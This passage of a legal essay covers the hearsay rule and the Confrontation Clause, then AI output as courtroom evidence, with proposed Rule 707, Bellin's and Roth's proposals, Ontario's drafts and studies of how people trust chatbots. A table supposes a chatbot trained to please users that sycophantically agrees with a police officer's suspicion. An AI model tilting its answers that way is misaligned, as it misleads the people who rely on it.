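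The Court abandoned that test in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004). Michael Crawford had stabbed a man named Lee and claimed self-defence. His wife, Sylvia, did not testify because he had invoked the marital privilege, but the jury heard her recorded police interview, which arguably undermined his claim. She was in custody at the time, the detectives often asked leading questions, and they had told her that her release depended on how the investigation went. The trial judge found her statement reliable, an appeal court found it unreliable, and the state's Supreme Court found it reliable for a different reason from the trial judge's.

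Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion, which the West Virginia Judiciary (2024) has posted online, rejects letting a judge admit an untested accusation because it seems reliable. Scalia accepted that the Confrontation Clause aims at reliable evidence, but he argued that it requires reliability to be tested by cross-examination, not by a judge's own assessment. He compared skipping that test to dispensing with a jury trial because the defendant is obviously guilty.

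He also argued that judges assessed reliability badly. One court trusted a statement because it was detailed, while another trusted one because the incriminating part was fleeting. Courts had treated both being in custody and not being in custody as signs of reliability. The Colorado Supreme Court relied in one case on the witness having spoken immediately after the events, and in another on the fact that two years had passed. In Sylvia's case, the trial judge stressed that she was an eyewitness, although she had told the police that she shut her eyes during part of the fight.

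These contradictions are a good argument against a vague test, but a stricter one might avoid many of them. Under the Canadian test in *Bradshaw*, for example, the judge must identify the specific danger in a statement and ask whether the supporting evidence rules it out. Scalia's argument about method is harder to answer, because it would apply even to a judge who was always right. But it rests on the text and history of the American clause, so it doesn't show that Canada or England should adopt the same rule.

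*Crawford* also relies on distrust of judges, rather than the distrust of jurors usually used to defend the hearsay rule. Scalia pointed out that the Crown gave reasons for trusting Cobham's confession at Raleigh's trial: Cobham had incriminated himself, had not spoken in anger and had received no promise of a pardon. A modern judge could have cited the same reasons under *Roberts*. Scalia thought safeguards should be rigid enough to survive a politically charged case in which the judges might not be impartial.

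### What the confrontation right covers

The right to confrontation under *Crawford* applies only to testimonial statements, roughly those made to serve as evidence. A formal accusation to the police is testimonial, but a casual remark to a friend is not. The prosecution can use a testimonial statement to prove its truth only if the declarant is unavailable and the defendant has had an earlier opportunity to cross-examine him. One exception is that a defendant loses the right if he keeps a witness away to prevent the witness from testifying.

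The bystander's shout is probably not testimonial, since he seems to have been trying to stop a thief. If he had instead given the police a signed statement the next morning and then disappeared, the jury could not hear it. This exclusion makes more sense on grounds of fairness than of accuracy. The signed statement might be more careful than the shout, but the state would have collected it for use against Danny and then denied him the chance to question the man who made it.

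*Crawford* therefore gives little support to the ordinary hearsay rule. In *Whorton v. Bockting* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the Confrontation Clause does not restrict non-testimonial hearsay at all, even if it is unreliable. Epstein imagines a state that creates a new hearsay exception for statements by injured people. A jury there could convict a man solely because the victim had told a friend that he broke her arm. Epstein argues that the constitutional guarantee of due process should still require some minimum reliability.

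Since *Crawford*, the Court has rejected some attempts to get around the right to confront witnesses. In *Hemphill v. New York* (2022), a trial judge had let the jury hear an absent man's statement to correct a misleading argument by the defence. Courthouse News quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor as saying that cross-examination, not a trial court's judgment, must test the reliability of evidence against the accused.

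*Smith v. Arizona* (2024) concerned experts who rely on someone else's work. As the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* explains, a laboratory analyst named Rast had tested substances seized from Smith's property and concluded that they were illegal drugs. She did not testify at his trial. Another analyst, Longoni, used her notes and report to give his own opinion about the substances. Arizona argued that the jury heard Rast's findings only as the basis for Longoni's opinion, not as proof of what the substances were.

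All nine justices voted to set aside the Arizona court's decision. According to SCOTUSblog's *Smith v. Arizona*, the Court held that when an absent analyst's statements support an expert's opinion only if they are true, the jury is hearing them for their truth. The engineer who relies on the mechanic presents the same problem. The Court did not decide whether Rast's notes and report were testimonial, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS addresses half of the Confrontation Clause analysis on substitute expert testimony* (2024) points out.

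Courts have since had to decide how far *Smith* extends. *Surrogate Testimony and the Sixth Amendment* describes a case in which a supervisor testified that a woman's blood contained THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, although a different analyst had tested it. The court held that this violated her rights because the jury could not accept the supervisor's opinion without believing the absent analyst. Georgia's Supreme Court, by contrast, let an expert testify about facts recorded in another person's autopsy report. The defendant argued in the *Johns Reply Brief* (2026) that this conflicted with decisions in three other states. On 20 April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case, leaving the disagreement unresolved (docket for *George Sharrod Johns, Petitioner v. Georgia*, 2025).

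The right also covers physically facing a witness. In *Pitts v. Mississippi* (2025), a trial judge had put a screen between a child witness and the defendant because a state law entitled children to one. Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* reports that the Supreme Court unanimously reversed because the judge had not found that this child needed it. In Douglas Peters's experiment, children identified a thief much less often when he was standing in front of them. If testifying in front of the accused has a similar effect, confrontation sometimes makes evidence less accurate, and only a reason other than accuracy could justify insisting on it.

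Pardo (2019), in *Confrontation After Scalia and Kennedy*, quotes one critic of *Crawford*, Sklansky, who complains that the rule "excludes too much probative evidence with too little justification". But Pardo also says there is little evidence of the disaster for criminal justice that some people feared, and cites Friedman's article *The Sky Is Still Not Falling*.

Some justices also want to reconsider *Crawford*. In *Franklin v. New York* (2025), Justice Samuel Alito wrote that newer historical research casts doubt on its account of the common law, and that the decision had not produced the predictable results promised. Amy Howe reported that Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed the Court might need to rethink its approach soon. The complaint about predictability is awkward for *Crawford* because Scalia made the same complaint about *Roberts*. Judges can disagree about which statements are testimonial,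 just as they could about which were reliable. In March 2026 the Court declined to decide whether a patient's statements to a sexual-assault nurse are testimonial, the issue in *Odeku v. Texas* (SCOTUSblog).

### Making lawyers produce the declarant

The evidence scholar Dale Nance argued in *The Best Evidence Principle* (1988) that many rules of evidence exist to make parties bring the best evidence reasonably available. On this view, the hearsay rule is meant to influence what lawyers do. If the passenger is not allowed to repeat what the mechanic said, the cyclist's lawyer has to find the mechanic and call him as a witness.

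This argument works even if jurors discount untested remarks correctly. In the earlier example with equal numbers of good and useless mechanics, the jury was wrong in 165 of 1,000 cases if it heard the remarks and discounted them correctly, 115 if cross-examination revealed the useless mechanics, and 280 if it heard nothing. With these numbers, exclusion causes fewer mistakes than admission only if it brings the mechanic to court in more than about 70% of cases, assuming that lawyers are equally likely to call good and useless ones.

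The American hearsay rule serves this purpose unevenly. Rule 804 fits it fairly well, because its exceptions apply only when the declarant is unavailable. Sevier quotes the drafters' explanation that live testimony is best but that suitable hearsay "is preferred over complete loss" of the declarant's evidence. The exceptions in Rule 803 don't fit, because a lawyer can use them even when the declarant is available to testify. Excluding an ordinary remark by someone who has since died doesn't fit either, because no better evidence from that person exists.

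Jurors may also give lawyers some of the incentive to call the declarant. In Sevier's experiments, hearsay was much less persuasive when the prosecutor had chosen not to call the declarant, so a lawyer whose declarant would make a good witness has reason to call him. But jurors can react this way only if they know or suspect that he was available. A judge could solve this by requiring the party to produce the declarant or explain why it can't, and admitting the hearsay if the explanation is good. This would provide most of the benefit of exclusion without losing statements by people who have died or disappeared.

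### Invented statements

People can also invent hearsay. If the stallholder falsely claimed to have seen Danny's face, Danny's lawyer could ask about the light, the distance and the thief's clothes. If he instead claimed that an unknown man shouted Danny's name, he would only have to invent a few words, and nobody would come forward to contradict him. Jurors who discounted this claim correctly would still give it some weight, so lying could help the prosecution, and excluding hearsay removes that incentive.

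Widespread lying would also make honest reports less useful. If passengers like the one in the earlier example invented remarks 30% of the time instead of 5%, the likelihood ratio of their reports would fall from about 5.4 to about 2.2. But excluding their reports doesn't make the honest ones more useful, because the jury then doesn't hear those either.

The rule is also poorly designed to stop witnesses from inventing statements. It covers letters and recordings, which usually leave little doubt about what the declarant said. It doesn't cover the passenger's testimony about the mechanic's words when the lawyer offers them only to show that the driver was warned, although the passenger could invent them just as easily. It also lets in a cellmate's claim that Danny confessed, which is the kind of statement witnesses have the clearest record of inventing. Requiring independent evidence that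 the declarant spoke, such as a phone record or a second listener, would address invention more directly.

### The stability of verdicts

Charles Nesson, a Harvard law professor, argued in *The Evidence or the Event?* (1985) that courts need the public to accept verdicts as statements about what happened, not just about the evidence. Hearsay can threaten that acceptance. Suppose a jury convicts Danny because of the shout, and a month later the bystander comes forward and says he meant a different Danny. People can usually defer to a jury that watched a witness and believed him, but this jury never saw the man it relied on. Excluding hearsay makes such embarrassments less likely.

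Park (1986) responded to Nesson in *The Hearsay Rule and the Stability of Verdicts*. One difficulty with Nesson's theory is that the law readily admits some hearsay from people who could later change their story, yet excludes much of what dead people said, even though they cannot recant. Witnesses who testify in court also recant. All three informants who testified against Curtis Flowers, for example, later admitted lying, and cross-examination had not prevented his convictions.

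Exclusion can also make verdicts less stable. If a jury acquitted Danny and newspapers then reported that a bystander had named him on the spot, many people would wonder why the jurors weren't told. It is also troubling to protect confidence in verdicts by keeping out evidence that might later prove embarrassing, because if the conviction was wrong, it is better for the bystander to turn up.

### What the public objects to

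Nesson's theory depends on what the public will accept, and Sevier has tested part of this. In his 2023 experiment based on Raleigh's trial, all participants read that the Crown convicted the defendant, and Sevier asked whether they were satisfied with the proceeding. Of the 122 people analysed, 90.2% were dissatisfied when the Crown used the nobleman's confession, compared with 52.5% when the nobleman testified and faced cross-examination.

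Participants who read the hearsay version worried more about both accuracy and fairness, but concerns about fairness explained more of their dissatisfaction. In Sevier's statistical model, they accounted for 57% of the effect of hearsay on satisfaction, while concerns about accuracy accounted for 13%. When he asked dissatisfied participants to choose between the two, 65.5% of those in the hearsay group leaned towards fairness. In the live-testimony group, half leaned towards accuracy. In the earlier study he was replicating, 79% had expressed their unhappiness in terms of fairness to the defendant.

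Participants clearly disliked the use of hearsay here, but their reasons are harder to separate. Most people in the hearsay group who explained their dissatisfaction mentioned the lack of cross-examination, but they could have wanted it because it is fair, because it exposes lies, or both. The model can't be used to distinguish these reasons either, because Sevier measured views on fairness, accuracy and satisfaction in the same questionnaire, and general annoyance with the trial could have affected all three.

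The experiment also makes the wrong comparison for deciding whether to exclude hearsay. Participants judged a trial with hearsay against a trial with the live accuser, and unsurprisingly preferred the accuser. When a declarant has died, the choice is between hearsay and no evidence from that person. Sevier concludes that the American public generally prefers the hearsay rule, but no participant read about a trial in which the judge kept the confession from the jury and the defendant went free. A treason trial run by the Crown may also make people think about fairness more than a dispute over a cyclist's injuries would.

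### Excluding only accusations

Sevier proposes a narrower rule based on these results. Courts would exclude accusatory hearsay, which he tentatively defines as hearsay in which the speaker deliberately accuses one of the parties of wrongdoing, even if the speaker never meant the words to be used in court. They would normally admit all other hearsay, unless the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value as evidence. The long list of exceptions based on reliability would disappear, and the rule would apply in both civil and criminal trials.

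He tested the idea in a pilot study about a man accused of murder after an alleged drug deal at a shopping mall. In one version, the man's brother-in-law testified to seeing the shooting. In two others, the jury heard the brother-in-law's accusation second-hand. The fourth version replaced the accusation with a phone company's record placing the defendant's phone near the mall. Participants rated the trial's fairness and legitimacy, with higher scores being better.

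| Evidence | Average fairness score |
|---|---|
| The brother-in-law testified | 4.66 |
| A detective repeated what he told the police | 3.38 |
| An informant repeated what he said in confidence | 3.44 |
| A company representative presented the phone record | 5.09 |

The two second-hand accusations scored significantly lower than the live accusation, and the accusation made in confidence also scored significantly lower than the phone record. The two second-hand accusations had nearly identical scores, so participants seemed not to care whether the accuser had intended to testify, the kind of distinction that matters under *Crawford*. But Sevier analysed only 124 people, about 31 in each group, and he warns that the study had limited power to detect differences. Judging by the spread of the scores, it would probably have missed many differences smaller than a full point. The similar scores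 are therefore weak evidence that people regard the two second-hand accusations as equally unfair.

The phone record creates a bigger problem because it differs from the other hearsay in more than one way. It isn't an accusation, and it is also a routine business record with no obvious motive to mislead, whereas the brother-in-law might have been the killer himself. People may have been distinguishing trustworthy from suspicious evidence, as the existing exceptions are meant to do. In a better test, the brother-in-law would say something that isn't an accusation, such as that he saw the defendant's car at the mall.

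The proposed rule would also have some strange effects. It would probably admit the mechanic's remark, even though it could lose the driver the case, because telling him that his brakes are failing doesn't accuse him of anything. It would exclude the bystander's shout, which American courts might now admit as an excited utterance, and a child's report to her mother that a doctor had assaulted her. Read literally, it would even exclude a defendant's own confession, although he doesn't need a chance to question himself.

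Sevier recognises some of these difficulties. He suggests that the public might tolerate exceptions for accusations by people who have died, and for domestic violence cases in which the defendant could be seen as responsible for his accuser's absence. The second exception is hard to reconcile with the fairness argument if its only basis is probable cause to believe that the defendant committed the crime. It would take away his right to challenge an accusation because the accusation is probably true, which is close to what Scalia objected to. With enough exceptions, the new rule would also lose its simplicity, which is one of its main attractions.

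Other scholars would abolish the hearsay rule. Sevier cites 1992 articles by Paul Milich and by Allen, who called the rule's death "well-deserved". The Confrontation Clause would still prevent American prosecutors from relying on an untested police statement. The drafters of the federal rules worried that abolition would therefore create an undesirable split between civil and criminal evidence. But a split makes sense if the main remaining reason for exclusion is fairness to someone facing prison, and England has had such a split since 1995.

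Sevier's main objection to abolition is that verdicts based on hearsay might lose public support. That is a serious concern for criminal trials, but his evidence doesn't yet show that people would rather exclude an absent accuser's statement than admit it. The case for abolition is stronger in civil trials, if parties must call available declarants when the other side asks to question them. In criminal trials, the hardest cases are informal accusations like the bystander's shout, which *Crawford* probably doesn't bar but Sevier's rule would. If the police could have found the bystander and didn't try, both fairness and the best-evidence principle favour exclusion. If they searched and failed, excluding the shout still protects Danny from an accuser he can't question, but the prosecutor can't call the bystander instead.

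## AI statements as evidence in court and how jurors weigh them

Suppose the police officer in Danny's case pastes the file into ChatGPT, asks who took the bag, and tells the jury at trial that it answered "Danny". Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, uses an example like this to argue that American evidence law has a gap. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he thinks the rules mostly work for AI, because an expert who relies on an AI tool must show that the tool is reliable. But no rule squarely stops an ordinary witness from telling the jury what ChatGPT concluded. If the officer had instead shown the file to a retired detective and repeated the detective's opinion to the jury, that would have been hearsay.

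### Why the hearsay rule does not apply

Rule 801 defines a declarant as the person who made the statement, and ChatGPT is not a person. Courts read the rule to require a human declarant long before ChatGPT existed. In *United States v. Hamilton* (2005), prosecutors relied on headers attached to images posted online, including a screen name and the date. The appeals court held that the headers were not hearsay because a computer had added them automatically, so no person had made a statement. Daily Journal's *AI-generated evidence in California courts* explains that California's hearsay law also requires a human declarant.

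This works well for a date on a header. The clock may be wrong, but a technician can check it, and jurors don't have to trust anybody's reasoning. But the answer about Danny is useful only if ChatGPT drew a sound conclusion from the file. Whether or not we call that conclusion a belief, jurors still have to infer the fact from the words, as they do with the bystander's shout.

The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules also thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't cover AI. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the solution to hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Excluding the mechanic's remark may make a lawyer find the mechanic to testify, while excluding ChatGPT's answer can't make ChatGPT a witness. This reason isn't enough on its own, though, because nobody can cross-examine a dead person either,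 and a dead person's statements are still hearsay.

Lawyers have tried the hearsay objection anyway. In *Malia LLC v. State Farm*, the insurer relied on a wind-speed report from a system that combined storm models, radar data and AI, and the policyholder argued that the report was hearsay, according to Internet Cases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?*. Danny's lawyer would have a better objection if ChatGPT's answer quoted the bystander, because that part would be a person's statement. The lawyer could also ask the judge to exclude the answer under her general power to keep out evidence that is much more likely to mislead than to help.

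He would have a strong case, because ChatGPT's answer is very weak evidence. A police file is mostly about the person the police suspect. To use invented numbers, if ChatGPT named the suspect in 95 of 100 files where he was guilty and in 85 of 100 where he was innocent, its answer would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

ChatGPT's answer also rests on evidence the jurors may already have heard. If they start out 60% sure that Danny is guilty, and the bystander's shout has a ratio of 3, they should end up about 82% sure. If ChatGPT then names Danny because the file mentions the shout, they have learned nothing new about the theft. But jurors who treated the answer as a second witness with a ratio of 3 would be counting the shout twice. They would become 93% sure, enough to convict if they need to be 90% sure.

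### Roth's safeguards for machines

In *Machine Testimony* (2017), the law professor Andrea Roth argues that courts have treated machine evidence incoherently, sometimes as hearsay, sometimes as a physical object and sometimes as a method behind an expert's opinion. She thinks some machine output depends on the credibility of its source, as testimony does, and she matches the ways a machine can mislead to the testimonial dangers. The examples in the last column apply her categories to Danny's case.

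| Danger in a human declarant | Machine equivalent | How it could affect the answer about Danny |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | Falsehood by design | Training rewarded answers that users liked, so the system tends to agree with the officer |
| Ambiguity | Inarticulateness | "Most likely suspect" means the likeliest person in the file, not someone who is probably guilty |
| Faulty perception or memory | Analytical error | The system confuses two times in the file or adds a sighting that nobody reported |

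A machine can produce falsehood by design without intending to deceive. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, programmed cars to emit less pollution during official tests than on the road, which made the test readings misleading. Questioning the technician who ran the test would not have revealed the programming.

Roth therefore proposes safeguards beyond cross-examination, including rules for designing and operating machines, disclosure and access before trial, and ways to challenge a machine's credibility in front of the jury. In Danny's case, the officer would have to hand over everything he typed and every answer he received. The defence could then run the same file with another man's name in place of Danny's. If ChatGPT named that man too, jurors would have a strong reason to ignore the original answer.

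That would be far more useful than asking the officer whether he trusts ChatGPT. But it takes time and expertise that many defendants can't pay for, and the developer may have replaced the version the officer used. In *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, Roth also recognises that transparency has limits for some deep neural networks, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Even with all of ChatGPT's code and training data, a defence expert might not be able to explain why it named Danny.

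Her later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, extends the argument to people. It groups machine output with statements by absent declarants, and even with information from animals, because cross-examination can't expose the flaws in any of them. On this view, AI has drawn attention to an old problem. Courts could require a party that offers the bystander's shout to disclose whatever the police know about him, rather than excluding the shout or admitting it untested.

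### Proposed Rule 707

The Advisory Committee took a narrower approach. It published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025, and *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces the text. The rule covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness, if the evidence "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". Rule 702 governs expert testimony. A judge could admit the machine's output only if it met the same four requirements:

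- It will help the jury.
- It is based on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- It reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

A second sentence exempted "simple scientific instruments". The rule was meant to stop parties from avoiding the requirements for expert witnesses by offering a machine's output instead of an expert's opinion.

The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Furman counts 3 that supported the rule without reservation, 27 that supported it with changes and 27 that opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often works like expert testimony, as its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* explains. The American Association for Justice, a bar association, argued that the rule was too broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated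 Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Many others also found the phrase "machine-generated" too broad because it could cover an email or a fax.

Some critics thought the rule would backfire. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) says the rule's text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. For example, a rule explaining how to present AI output without an expert might make the practice look normal.

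People also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. According to testimony in the packet for the Advisory Committee's January 2026 hearing, it was improbable that anyone would offer AI output without an expert. The Department of Justice told the committee that the problem had not yet arisen and that it would prefer no rule, since judges can already require an expert. But Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished software that copies the contents of a phone from an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and relationships. The AI tool does an analyst's work, and Roth told the committee that a judge could currently admit its conclusions through an ordinary witness without applying Rule 702.

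Prosecutors offer much of this evidence and defenders have to answer it, so neither side's view of the problem is neutral. Still, the defenders' claim is more informative, because not having seen a type of evidence doesn't show that nobody is using it.

In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence, and to require a party to give notice before using AI evidence. Members considered requiring an expert at trial in every case, but preferred a version that ordinarily requires one only to persuade the judge that the system is reliable. In exceptional circumstances, a party could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation studies. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the output, unless such studies show a low error rate.

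Relying on test results is a sensible compromise for a system that does one job. If a face-matching tool is right in 99% of realistic tests, a jury can use its result without knowing how it works. But a tool with a low overall error rate might do much worse on blurred footage, so under the draft note judges should ask whether the tests resembled the case at hand.

ChatGPT's answer about Danny would almost certainly fail these requirements, because the officer has no evidence about how often ChatGPT correctly identifies thieves from police files. It is less clear that Rule 707 would apply, because the rule covers only output that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it, and working out who took a bag may not require expertise. A prosecutor could argue that ChatGPT did what any careful reader might do. The better response is that a careful reader who didn't see the theft wouldn't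 be allowed to give the jury his opinion either, but that objection comes from other rules.

The rule is stalled. Proskauer reports that the committee supervising the drafters sent it back for further study in June. The drafters met again in Boston on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years.

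### Bellin's extension of the hearsay rule

Bellin proposes a simpler change, expanding the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. ChatGPT's answer would then be inadmissible unless it fitted an exception. This would close the gap that Rule 707 might leave, because the hearsay rule would apply whether or not naming a thief requires expertise.

ChatGPT's answer doesn't fit any of the obvious hearsay exceptions. ChatGPT did not perceive the theft, so it was not describing an event as it happened, and the officer asked for the answer as part of an investigation, so it isn't a routine business record. The residual exception wouldn't apply either, because the witness statements in the file are better evidence than a chatbot's opinion of them.

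Other AI statements would have a better chance of being admitted. If software routinely transcribes calls to a garage, its transcripts might qualify as business records. Information from a navigation service might fit the exception for directories and similar compilations that the public generally relies on. If an AI assistant in the driver's car had told him that his brakes were failing, the cyclist could still use the message, like the mechanic's remark, to show that the driver had been warned.

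Bellin calls the hearsay framework "surprisingly well-suited" to AI. It gives the right result for the officer, and judges already know how to use it, but several of its exceptions rely on assumptions about people. Suppose a car's computer records "cyclist ahead" a fraction of a second before a collision. This looks like a present sense impression, an exception that relies on speed which is supposed to keep people honest. Speed doesn't help here, because the computer's main weakness is that it may mistake a shadow for a cyclist. The exception would admit the record without anyone showing how often the computer makes that mistake, whereas under Rule 707 a judge would consider the error rate if the record counted as expert evidence.

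Haub Advocacy Blog also warns that treating AI statements as hearsay could limit tools that businesses and the police use every day. How serious this is depends on what counts as AI. A wide definition could revive arguments about automatic headers like the one at issue in *Hamilton*, and a narrow one would leave gaps. Rule 707's drafters also have to define AI, so this difficulty is not a reason to prefer their approach.

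Section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 already addresses part of this problem in English criminal law. If a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, the party offering it must prove that the information was accurate. The prosecutor would therefore have to prove the facts in the file before using ChatGPT's answer. This guards against bad inputs, but ChatGPT can also draw a bad conclusion from accurate ones. HKU Law's *Shilun Zhou on Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted* (2026) describes Zhou's analysis of how the Act's hearsay rule applies to "chatbot-generated opinion".

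The table compares the American approaches.

| Approach | What the judge would ask | Likely result for the officer's testimony | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | Is it more misleading than useful? | Depends on the judge | No clear rule |
| Roth | Can the other side examine and test the system? | Jurors may hear it, along with the results of any tests | Expensive for defendants |
| Rule 707, May 2026 draft | Has the party shown that the output is reliable? | Excluded if the rule applies | May not cover ordinary reasoning |
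| Bellin | Does the statement fit a hearsay exception? | Excluded | Some exceptions make little sense for machines |

These proposals can work together. A court could exclude AI statements by default, as Bellin suggests, and replace the exceptions designed for people with a requirement that the party offering the statement show how accurate the system is on similar cases. It could then give the other side the access that Roth recommends. Bellin's rule alone would be enough for the officer's testimony, because the jury loses almost nothing when the judge excludes that testimony.

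### Ontario's draft rules

Ontario is preparing its own rules for civil cases. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, describes a draft by a committee under Justice Peter Lauwers of the province's Court of Appeal. If a party admits that AI produced some of its evidence, the court could require the party to identify the system, its training data, the inputs and the prompts, and to show that the result is valid and reliable. The committee has submitted the draft to the Attorney General, and Lauwers expected revised wording in November 2026.

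Lauwers gives the example of asking an AI system to compare a worker's productivity, or the worker's *lack* of productivity, with that of colleagues. The two prompts would produce materially different answers. But a prompt can also reveal a lawyer's strategy, and legal privilege may protect it, so the draft leaves disclosure to the judge. A party can keep its prompts secret, but Lauwers warns that the court may then refuse to admit the evidence.

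Leading prompts raise a problem similar to that of leading questions in interviews of children. If the woman sues Danny and her lawyer asks ChatGPT to "explain how Danny took the bag", the answer will probably be based on the premise that he did. Mock jurors had trouble allowing for leading questions that an interviewer's report left out, and they would have the same difficulty with a missing prompt. But an exchange with a chatbot usually leaves a written record, unlike a parent's conversation with a child. Ontario's courts could solve much of the problem by requiring that record, perhaps with only the judge reading any privileged parts.

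A second draft rule covers AI material that a party presents as something else, such as a fabricated video. A court that found the material was AI-generated would presume it inadmissible. An American working draft would apply at an earlier stage. The challenger would first have to produce evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the item was probably genuine. The officer's testimony raises a different issue from fakes, because nobody disputes that ChatGPT named Danny.

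### How much weight people give AI statements

Many of these proposals assume that jurors would trust machines too much. Roth worries that jurors will miss errors because a tool seems objective. In its draft note, the committee advises judges to consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. These predictions are reasonable, but so was the prediction that jurors would overvalue hearsay, and mock jurors discounted hearsay instead.

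Researchers have studied mock jurors and hearsay for more than thirty years, but ChatGPT has been public only since late 2022. Some of the new legal research addresses a different question. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier, for example, examine whether judges and jurors can tell real media from synthetic media, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). The studies below are about how ordinary people use advice from computers, and none was a mock trial, so they are only indirect evidence about juries.

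In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, showed them advice, and let them guess again. Everyone saw the same advice, but some thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from other people. On average, the first group moved about 45% of the way towards the advice and the second about 30%, so the label alone made people rely on it more. That doesn't prove that the first group overvalued the advice, because if it was much better than their own guesses, even 45% was too little.

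People can also lose trust in a machine too quickly. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched a forecasting model make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. A lawyer who showed jurors one absurd answer from ChatGPT might therefore make them distrust a system that is usually right. This would help Danny, but it could make a verdict less accurate if the evidence came from a well-tested tool.

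In an experiment closer to police work, John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin (2020, *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*) had volunteers rate how similar two faces looked. Some first saw a decision about whether the faces matched, supposedly made by either a computer or a person. The decision shifted their ratings, and the supposed source made no difference, although they said they trusted people less at this task. So a juror who hears that software matched Danny to a blurred image may see the resemblance herself and count it as separate evidence. Jailhouse informants had a similar effect on how people judged handwriting.

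The best test of the accuracy argument compares people's trust with how often the system is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked participants to read chatbots' answers to factual questions and estimate the chance that each was correct. Participants overestimated that chance when they read the chatbots' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence.

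That is evidence of overvaluing, which most hearsay experiments can't provide. It suggests the officer would do more harm by reading out three fluent paragraphs of reasoning than by saying only that ChatGPT named Danny. But the participants were answering quiz questions with no lawyer to point out mistakes, and the models were much weaker than those of late 2026. If models' accuracy has grown faster than people's trust in them, the gap between the two may have narrowed.

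It may also matter whether people know they are reading AI output. In *Objection Overruled!*, Eike Schneiders and colleagues (2025) showed people legal advice from lawyers and from a chatbot. People who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the chatbot's advice, while those who knew were about equally willing to act on either. This supports disclosure rules like Ontario's, since the chatbot's advantage seemed to come from how it wrote. The study gives little support to the idea that seeing the name "ChatGPT" would make jurors too trusting.

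Cross-examining an expert might help jurors weigh AI statements, but the research on this is about scientific studies, not AI. Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera (2008) tested whether an opposing expert could teach mock jurors to recognise flawed research, but the expert made them more sceptical of expert testimony whether or not the research was flawed. Cross-examination was more effective in a study by Jacqueline Austin and Kovera (2015), where mock jurors were better at noticing a missing control group when a lawyer's questions dealt directly with it.

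These results suggest that specific questions are better than general warnings that AI makes mistakes. An expert could say how often a face-matching tool fails on footage like the video in the case, and jurors could adjust the weight they give its matches. But no expert is likely to know how often ChatGPT is right about stolen bags. Danny's lawyer would probably learn more by asking the officer what he typed and whether the file mentioned any other suspect.

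## Whether AI claims that cannot be probed should be discounted

Suppose the driver had described a grinding noise to a chatbot instead of a mechanic, and the chatbot had said his brake pads were worn out. No rule of evidence applies at home, so he has to decide for himself how much weight to give the answer.

The case against hearsay suggests, by analogy, that listeners should allow for hidden errors in a chatbot's answer when they can't probe it. A sensible listener makes a similar allowance for a statement nobody could question, and a chatbot's answer can also be wrong in ways it doesn't reveal.

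However, a lack of testing is a problem only when sources vary in quality and questioning would separate the good from the bad. In the earlier example, a mechanic's untested remark lost most of its value because half of all mechanics were useless and nobody could tell which kind had spoken. If every mechanic had been good, an untested remark would have been worth as much as a tested one. Whether to discount an AI claim therefore depends on how much questioning would reveal and on what the listener already knows about the system.

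Probing a source also differs from checking a claim. If the driver takes the wheel off and sees bare metal, he no longer needs to trust the chatbot. The analogy with hearsay applies only to claims he has to take at least partly on trust.

### Questioning a model that is still available

While the driver still has access to the chatbot, he can test it in ways that no lawyer could test the mechanic. He can reword the question so that it doesn't hint at the brakes, ask for sources and read them, or ask another company's model what is wrong with the answer. He can also repeat the question in a new conversation. A human witness remembers his earlier answers and tries to stay consistent with them, but a chatbot in a new conversation usually has no record of what it said before. An answer that changes between conversations deserves little weight, but the driver learns less from one that stays the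 same, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, turned this kind of questioning into a procedure that they modelled on cross-examination. One language model, the examinee, makes a factual claim. A second model, the examiner, tries to find out whether the claim is true. (The same model can play both parts, with different instructions.)

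1. The examiner reads the claim and writes questions about it, which the examinee answers.
2. The examiner reads the answers and can ask follow-up questions, for up to five rounds.
3. The examiner decides whether the claim is correct. If it reaches no clear decision, the claim counts as rejected.

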